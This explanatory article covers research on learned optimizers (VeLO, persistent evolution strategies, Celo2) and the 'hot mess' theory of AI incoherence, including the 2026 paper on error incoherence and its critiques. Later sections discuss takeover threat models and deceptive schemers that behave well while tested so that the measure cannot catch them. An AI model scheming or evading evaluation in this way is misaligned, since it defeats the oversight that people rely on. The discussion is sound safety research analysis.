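Researchers can limit exploding gradients by cutting each training run into short segments and differentiating through one segment at a time. But this favors optimizers that make quick gains. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, using a loss that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others.

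A version with two weights, a and b, shows the problem. The loss is ½a² + ½ · 0.01 · b², and training starts at a = 1 and b = 10, so each weight contributes half of the initial loss of 1. The gradient for a includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Learning rate | Average loss after 10 steps | Average loss after 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 throughout | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 1 throughout | 0.91 | 0.51 |
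| 1, then 0.1 for the last 20 steps | 0.91 | 0.05 |

Small steps average out the noise in *a*, which lowers the loss immediately, but they barely move *b*. The best schedule starts with large steps, which bring *b* down while *a* keeps jumping around, and ends with a few small steps to settle *a*. Anyone who judges by the next ten steps will choose a step size of 0.1 every time and never find this schedule.

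In experiments on real networks, Wu and colleagues found that looking 100 steps ahead produced learning rates several orders of magnitude too small. Metz's group saw the same effect when they tuned Adam's learning rate on MNIST. They started close to the best value, but short segments lowered the rate and worsened the results.

### Persistent evolution strategies

Evolution strategies avoid differentiating through the run. They add a small random change ε to the optimizer's weights, try both θ + ε and θ − ε, and compare the results:

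ĝ = ε · [ L(θ + ε) − L(θ − ε) ] / (2σ²)

Here L is the meta-loss and σ² is the variance of ε. The average of ĝ over many random draws is the gradient of a blurred meta-loss, in which the value at each point is an average over its surroundings. Blurring smooths out cliffs and fine fractal detail. Metz and colleagues combined this estimate with ordinary gradients to meta-train a network of about 1,000 weights. On the type of task it had trained for, it was faster than tuned Adam in wall-clock time as well as in steps. They believed it was the first learned optimizer to achieve this.

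The remaining problem is speed. Evolution strategies on complete runs give only one update to θ per run, while using them on short segments brings back the bias towards quick gains. Sohl-Dickstein, Metz and their intern Paul Vicol found a way to use short segments without this bias. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, described a procedure that works as follows:

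1. Make several pairs of copies of the model to be trained, and give each copy a running total ξ, which starts at zero.
2. Draw a new random change ε for each pair. One copy trains with θ + ε and the other with θ − ε.
3. Train every copy for a short segment, perhaps 50 steps, and record its loss.
4. Add each copy's latest change to its running total ξ.
5. Multiply each copy's loss by its ξ, average over all the copies, divide by σ², and use the result to update θ.
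6. Let each copy continue from where it stopped, and return to step 2.

Ordinary evolution strategies would restart all the copies from a shared state after each segment and multiply the loss by the latest ε alone. Suppose a positive ε means a larger learning rate, and the loss in the second segment changes by −1.0 · ε₁ + 0.3 · ε₂. A larger learning rate in the first segment then lowers this loss, while a larger one in the second segment raises it. Multiplying by ε₂ alone gives an average gradient of 0.3, so ordinary evolution strategies lower the learning rate. Multiplying by ε₁ + ε₂ instead gives −0.7, the true combined effect, and so raises the learning rate.

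Vicol and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased for the blurred meta-loss. The proof assumes θ is fixed during a run, but in practice θ changes after every segment, so updates have to be small. The estimate can also get noisier as the number of segments grows. In a test that meta-trained an optimizer on 1,000-step runs split into four-step segments, the new method reached lower losses than ordinary evolution strategies, and its results varied less between random starts.

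### VeLO

The group's largest experiment was *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), with Sohl-Dickstein as the last of eleven authors. The name stands for "versatile learned optimizer", and the aim was a single optimizer that could train almost anything without tuning. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) had already moved to a large collection of training tasks and used a learned optimizer to train new ones from scratch.

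VeLO runs an LSTM with 512 units for each weight matrix or other block of weights. The LSTM's inputs include averages of the gradients, the current loss and how much of the training is complete. It generates the weights of a tiny network, with two hidden layers of four units each, that calculates the update for each weight in the block. Because a model has far fewer blocks than weights, running the LSTM once per block takes much less computation than running it for every weight.

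For meta-training, the group generated tasks by randomly combining model types, datasets, sizes and loss functions. The models included image classifiers, transformers and other learned optimizers. Meta-training took about four weeks and used roughly 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for a month. The group used ordinary evolution strategies rather than the persistent version, and applied them to complete training runs. This was much less efficient, but it simplified targeting the lowest loss at the end of training and reduced communication between chips.

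They tested VeLO on 83 fairly small tasks that each took under an hour on one chip. They counted how many steps Adam, with a tuned learning rate, needed to match the training loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. VeLO was faster on all 83 tasks, more than four times as fast on about half of them, and more than 16 times as fast on over 14%. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also outperformed the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, a more flexible relative of Adam. VeLO had also learned its own learning rate schedule, with a warm-up at the start and a decay towards the end.

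These tasks resembled the ones used in meta-training. Metz and colleagues were frank about what happened elsewhere:

- VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion, it did worse than an untuned standard optimizer that used a quarter as much data per step.
- Its advantage faded as runs approached 200,000 steps.
- It was poor at continuing to train a model that had already finished a run, as people do when they adapt a model to a new task.
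- In one reinforcement learning test, it taught a simulated four-legged robot only to stand still.

### Was it worth the compute?

Training VeLO took an enormous amount of compute, which could be worthwhile only if many people used the optimizer on new problems. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues tested it in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) on four larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark group, against five hand-designed optimizers with default settings. An optimizer scored 1 if it reached the target fastest on every task.

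| Optimizer | Training target, by time | Training target, by steps | Validation target, by time | Validation target, by steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, told to expect 75% as many steps | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

VeLO did badly on training loss, which it had learned to minimize, but better on validation data, which the model doesn't see in training. Rezk and colleagues suggested that this was partly luck, because on several of the tasks a model does worse on validation data if it fits its training data too closely, and VeLO's models fitted theirs less closely. They also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. The user has to specify the expected number of training steps, and on two of the tasks, whether VeLO reached the training target in time depended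 on this number.

Four tasks is a small sample, and the original paper reported that VeLO matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six MLCommons tasks. Rezk's group thought their default Adam might have had a better learning rate schedule than the original paper's tuned Adam. Still, both papers found that VeLO was weaker on tasks unlike its training set, which include the large models for which a faster optimizer would save the most money.

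### Cheaper learned optimizers

In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained an optimizer in 4.5 GPU-hours on four image classification tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. VeLO's meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months, or nearly 3 million chip-hours. Celo2 still trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the models in its meta-training, and beat both VeLO and well-tuned AdamW, a common version of Adam.

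Part of the explanation is that Celo2 has less to learn, because the user chooses the learning rate and its schedule, and the optimizer rescales the network's output to a standard size. It also borrows a step from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024, to keep a few directions from dominating the update to each weight matrix. Moudgil and colleagues found Celo2 competitive with Muon. They meta-trained it with persistent evolution strategies, which the earlier learned optimizer had not used.

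Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) also used persistent evolution strategies in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*. One of them, James Harrison of Google DeepMind, had worked on VeLO. They noticed that always starting meta-training from an untrained model wastes effort, because optimizers soon learn to handle the early steps but fail at later ones. Their method often starts from a saved point late in an earlier run instead. To keep this stable, the learned optimizer at first imitates Adam or Muon, then gradually switches to minimizing the loss by itself. Meta-training took less than seven GPU-hours. Celo2 trained this way beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but lost to Muon at 1.3 billion.

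Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their optimizers adapt less well to changes in model size than the best hand-designed ones. They hope that Yang and Hu's scaling rules from wide-network theory and meta-training on more than four tiny tasks will help. They wrote that hand-designed optimizers such as Adam and Muon were still the dominant choice in practice as of July 2026.

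## Do smarter AI systems fail less coherently? The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein has also written about how advanced AI might go wrong. In one well-known argument, people first build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans, then improve them until they are superintelligent, meaning much more capable than any person or institution. These machines are extremely effective at pursuing whatever goal they learned in training. If that goal differs even slightly from what people want, the argument goes, the result is a disaster, because seizing power helps with almost any goal. In the standard example, a machine assigned to make paperclips overthrows governments and covers the Earth with factories.

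In March 2023 he published an essay on his blog questioning the third step, which assumes that a superintelligent machine will also be "supercoherent", pursuing one fixed goal far more consistently than any human or institution does. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this because humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, have conflicting goals that change over time, and they often sabotage themselves. When language models misbehave, they do something ill-conceived that depends on small details of the prompt or on chance, and they rarely seem to be pursuing another clear goal.

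His counter-hypothesis, the hot mess theory of intelligence, is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. If so, AI failures should look more like industrial accidents than a takeover.

### A survey of fourteen scientists

To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had or were working towards a PhD, most of them with research experience in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four wrote lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human organizations, 60 entities in all. Five people, including the one who had listed the organisms, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Nobody knew the hypothesis or ranked both qualities. The coherence raters considered how well a single fixed goal explained each entity's behavior, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining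 behavior".

Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent. Across categories, machine learning models ranked as much less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted the coherence question differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot, based on subjective judgments from a small group of similar people. He also suggested that smart entities might look incoherent only because people can't follow their plans, and that very intelligent systems might use their intelligence to become more coherent. He wrote that it would be a warning sign if intelligence and coherence started to rise together.

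Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, found other problems. One noted that organizations become famous by being either clever or well-coordinated, so the two qualities can look opposed in a list of famous organizations even if they are unrelated in general. Another pointed out that a thermostat counts as highly coherent in the essay only because it does so little.

A more serious objection is that a powerful but incoherent agent can still do enormous harm. One commenter wrote that people are much less consistent than amoebas, but they kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain. Sohl-Dickstein had partly conceded this in the essay, suggesting that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 and a coherent fraction of 0.9 would score 9, while one with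 a capability of 100 and a fraction of 0.5 would score 50, making it far more dangerous despite being less coherent. So even if the survey is right about coherence, it doesn't show that smarter systems are safer.

### Incoherence as a share of error

A footnote in the essay restated the hypothesis in terms of bias and variance, which are easier to measure. Three years later, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments based on that idea. Alexander Hägele did the research in the Anthropic Fellows Program in summer 2025, with Sohl-Dickstein as the senior member of the team.

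The group gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behavior is from the correct answer. Variance is how much individual attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, with both summed over a set of questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if nearly all the error comes from variation between attempts.

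The table gives an example for a question with four options. Each answer is written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. The example uses squared distances, one of the versions that Hägele and colleagues tested. The figures are calculated from the definition, not taken from experiments.

| Behavior | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the same wrong answer | 2 | 0 | 0 |
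| A random guess among the four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right 90% of the time, with errors spread evenly | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |
| One fixed harmful answer in a random 1% of runs, otherwise right | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

The last row may be surprising because all its errors are identical. If a model has only one wrong answer and gives it with probability p, its error-incoherence is 1 − p, so the measure rises as the mistake becomes rarer.

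### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. All of these models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The tasks were:

- GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge;
- SWE-bench, in which a model fixes real software problems and unit tests check the result;
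- questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals.

The group collected at least 30 attempts per question. On every type of task, error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. For safety questions with no single correct answer, the group measured how much the meaning of the answers varied, and this also rose with the length of reasoning. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently almost every time.

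Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the link between longer reasoning and incoherence. To check, the group split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent.

Another explanation, from a separate critique on LessWrong, is that a long chain of reasoning may justify more of the answer options than a short one can. This would be a property of the question and would make longer attempts vary more, whichever model was answering. The explanation is consistent with the correlation, but it makes it harder to conclude that longer reasoning causes a model to lose track of its goal. Hägele and colleagues did not test any mechanism.

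Raising a model's reasoning budget had a different effect from natural variation in reasoning length. It improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The group thought this might be because a larger budget gives a model more chances to notice and correct its mistakes.

Averaging several attempts helped more predictably. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For the random guesser in the table, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.75 to about 0.19 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. But an AI system that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

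### Are larger models less coherent?

The results for model size were mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy.

The trend was clearer in an artificial task. The group trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a hand-written program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Unlike the learned optimizers in Sohl-Dickstein's earlier work, which had to find good updates themselves, these models copied an existing method. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

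Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues showed in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026) that the measure itself could produce the trend with size. The original paper's main results use a logarithmic version of the measure. When each attempt is a single letter, this version puts nearly all the weight of the "average" answer on the most common one. If that answer is right, the bias almost disappears and the rest of the error counts as variance. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented results. A model that was right eight times out of nine had an error-incoherence of 1.000, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125.

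As a model gets more accurate, more questions fall into the first group, so its score can rise even if its answers become more consistent. Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the data for the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 model families using four other measures, such as how often two attempts at a question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family.

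This flaw seriously weakens the claim about size, but it weakens the finding about long reasoning less. Models are less accurate on questions that need more reasoning. The flaw should therefore lower error-incoherence on those questions, but the group found an increase.

Graham and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each model 175 short, clear questions 20 times each, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The questions had obvious good answers or high stakes, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. The 16 standard models rarely contradicted themselves. Depending on the model, they took the same position in all 20 answers for 71% to 94% of the questions.

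Models that researchers trained on narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, were much less consistent. One model gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Graham and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that such models are good stand-ins for a coherent misaligned AI.

These results suggest that today's leading models are not a hot mess on simple questions. They provide little evidence about long tasks, because the standard models ran with reasoning turned off or set to low, and none of them had to carry out a series of actions.

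### The argument over the word "incoherence"

The paper and an accompanying blog post drew criticism as soon as they appeared in February 2026. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM (2026) argued that Hägele's group had used "incoherence", a word for something people already cared about, to name a different, technical quantity. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't pursue a goal effectively, but a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as highly "incoherent" while making almost no errors. RobertM saw no reason to be reassured about what such a model would do.

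He also accused the group of emphasizing results selectively. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, incoherence fell with model size on four of the five groups of questions. He thought the imitation optimizer was irrelevant to misalignment because the small models failed because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal.

A co-author replied under the post that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. The group had not studied whether errors within a single run fit together. This is a large gap, because a model that competently carried out a harmful plan in a random 1% of runs would match the last row of the table and score 0.99, even though its behavior within each of those runs was coherent.

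Sohl-Dickstein replied separately and agreed that parts of the blog post were sloppy. The group had written it much more hastily than the paper, although more people would probably read it. "This was my fault – I'm sorry," he wrote, adding that he regretted wasting a chance to explain the ideas to a larger audience.

In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues mostly use the term "error incoherence" and call the link with model intelligence inconsistent. They changed the claim that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence" to the narrower claim that it doesn't imply more coherent errors. They also replaced a general warning about unpredictable AI with a paragraph on the limits of their method. They kept an example in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

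Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper itself on several points:

- **Model size.** Two of the three comparisons, the survey and the imitation optimizer, showed a clear link between intelligence and incoherence. His own conclusion was only that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent.
- **Rare errors.** He thought the low-bias model in RobertM's example would be a much better one to have. If it pursued a wrong goal, that goal would not be the same across copies of the model or over time, unless its makers had trained it to pursue something harmful.
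- **Deceptive schemers.** RobertM had complained that the paper ignored AI systems that behave well until they can get away with something else. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system consistently achieves an unwanted outcome, so its failures count as bias.
- **Superintelligence.** RobertM thought experiments on small models said almost nothing about superintelligent ones. Sohl-Dickstein answered that modern AI depends on trends that extend reliably from toy systems to powerful models. He trusted measured trends more than thought experiments.
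- **Training.** The paper had argued that almost no dynamical systems act as optimizers. RobertM answered that almost none write grammatical English either, but training produces systems that do. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was his point, because every useful property takes work to instill. AI companies work hard to reduce errors, but they aren't trying to change how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance.

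His answer about schemers is right only if the test includes the situation in which the system misbehaves. In that case, the system makes the same bad choice every time and scores 0. If the system recognizes the test and behaves perfectly, there are no errors to divide. A system that misbehaves in a random 1% of runs scores 0.99. The measure can't rule out a schemer that avoids mistakes while it is being tested.

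The reply on extrapolation has a similar weakness. A trend in error-incoherence might well continue up to superintelligence, but if the score rises only because errors become rare, the rise doesn't indicate how dangerous the remaining errors are.

Another commenter made a better case for the paper's relevance. Some people who worry about AI takeover expect models to become generally competent before they reliably learn the right goals. Such a model should fail consistently, because it would pursue the wrong goals competently. Finding that failures are mostly inconsistent is some evidence against that expectation, though the commenter called it "extremely weak evidence", which seems fair.

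### Goodhart's law and the pace of AI

Hägele and colleagues still saw bad goals as a risk. They expected a badly chosen training objective to become the main source of a model's errors as the model improved. Sohl-Dickstein had described the same danger in a November 2022 essay about Goodhart's law. Under that law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In what he called the strong version, optimizing the measure too effectively produces a worse result on the real goal than not trying at all. For example, standardized tests can improve schools at first, but if teachers focus too narrowly on the tests, students learn less.

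He explained this through overfitting, in which a network does better on its training data but worse on new data. He fitted three models to the same ten points. The one with four parameters was too simple to match them exactly but gave a sensible curve. The one with ten parameters matched every point but swung wildly elsewhere, while the one with 10,000 matched every point and stayed smooth. Extra capacity can therefore fix overfitting, but he warned that making institutions better at pursuing the wrong goals was a terrible idea. He wrote that this law was behind most of his fears about AI.

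In an August 2025 talk, Sohl-Dickstein told young scientists to plan their careers around the likelihood that machines would be able to do their intellectual work within about two to five years. He also described early results suggesting that organizations of many AI agents were more capable than single agents but generally less aligned. In the 2023 essay, he had wondered whether combining models this way might make them more coherent.

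The talk included two forecasts that we can now check. The research organization METR had found that the length of task AI could complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. Extending that trend, Sohl-Dickstein predicted that models would complete a full day of intellectual work, with 50% success, in early 2027. By December 2026, they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has been slightly faster than he predicted, at least in software. He also thought it quite likely that models would solve open problems in theoretical mathematics within about six months. They have since solved some of the most famous ones, with the most results coming in the second half of 2026.
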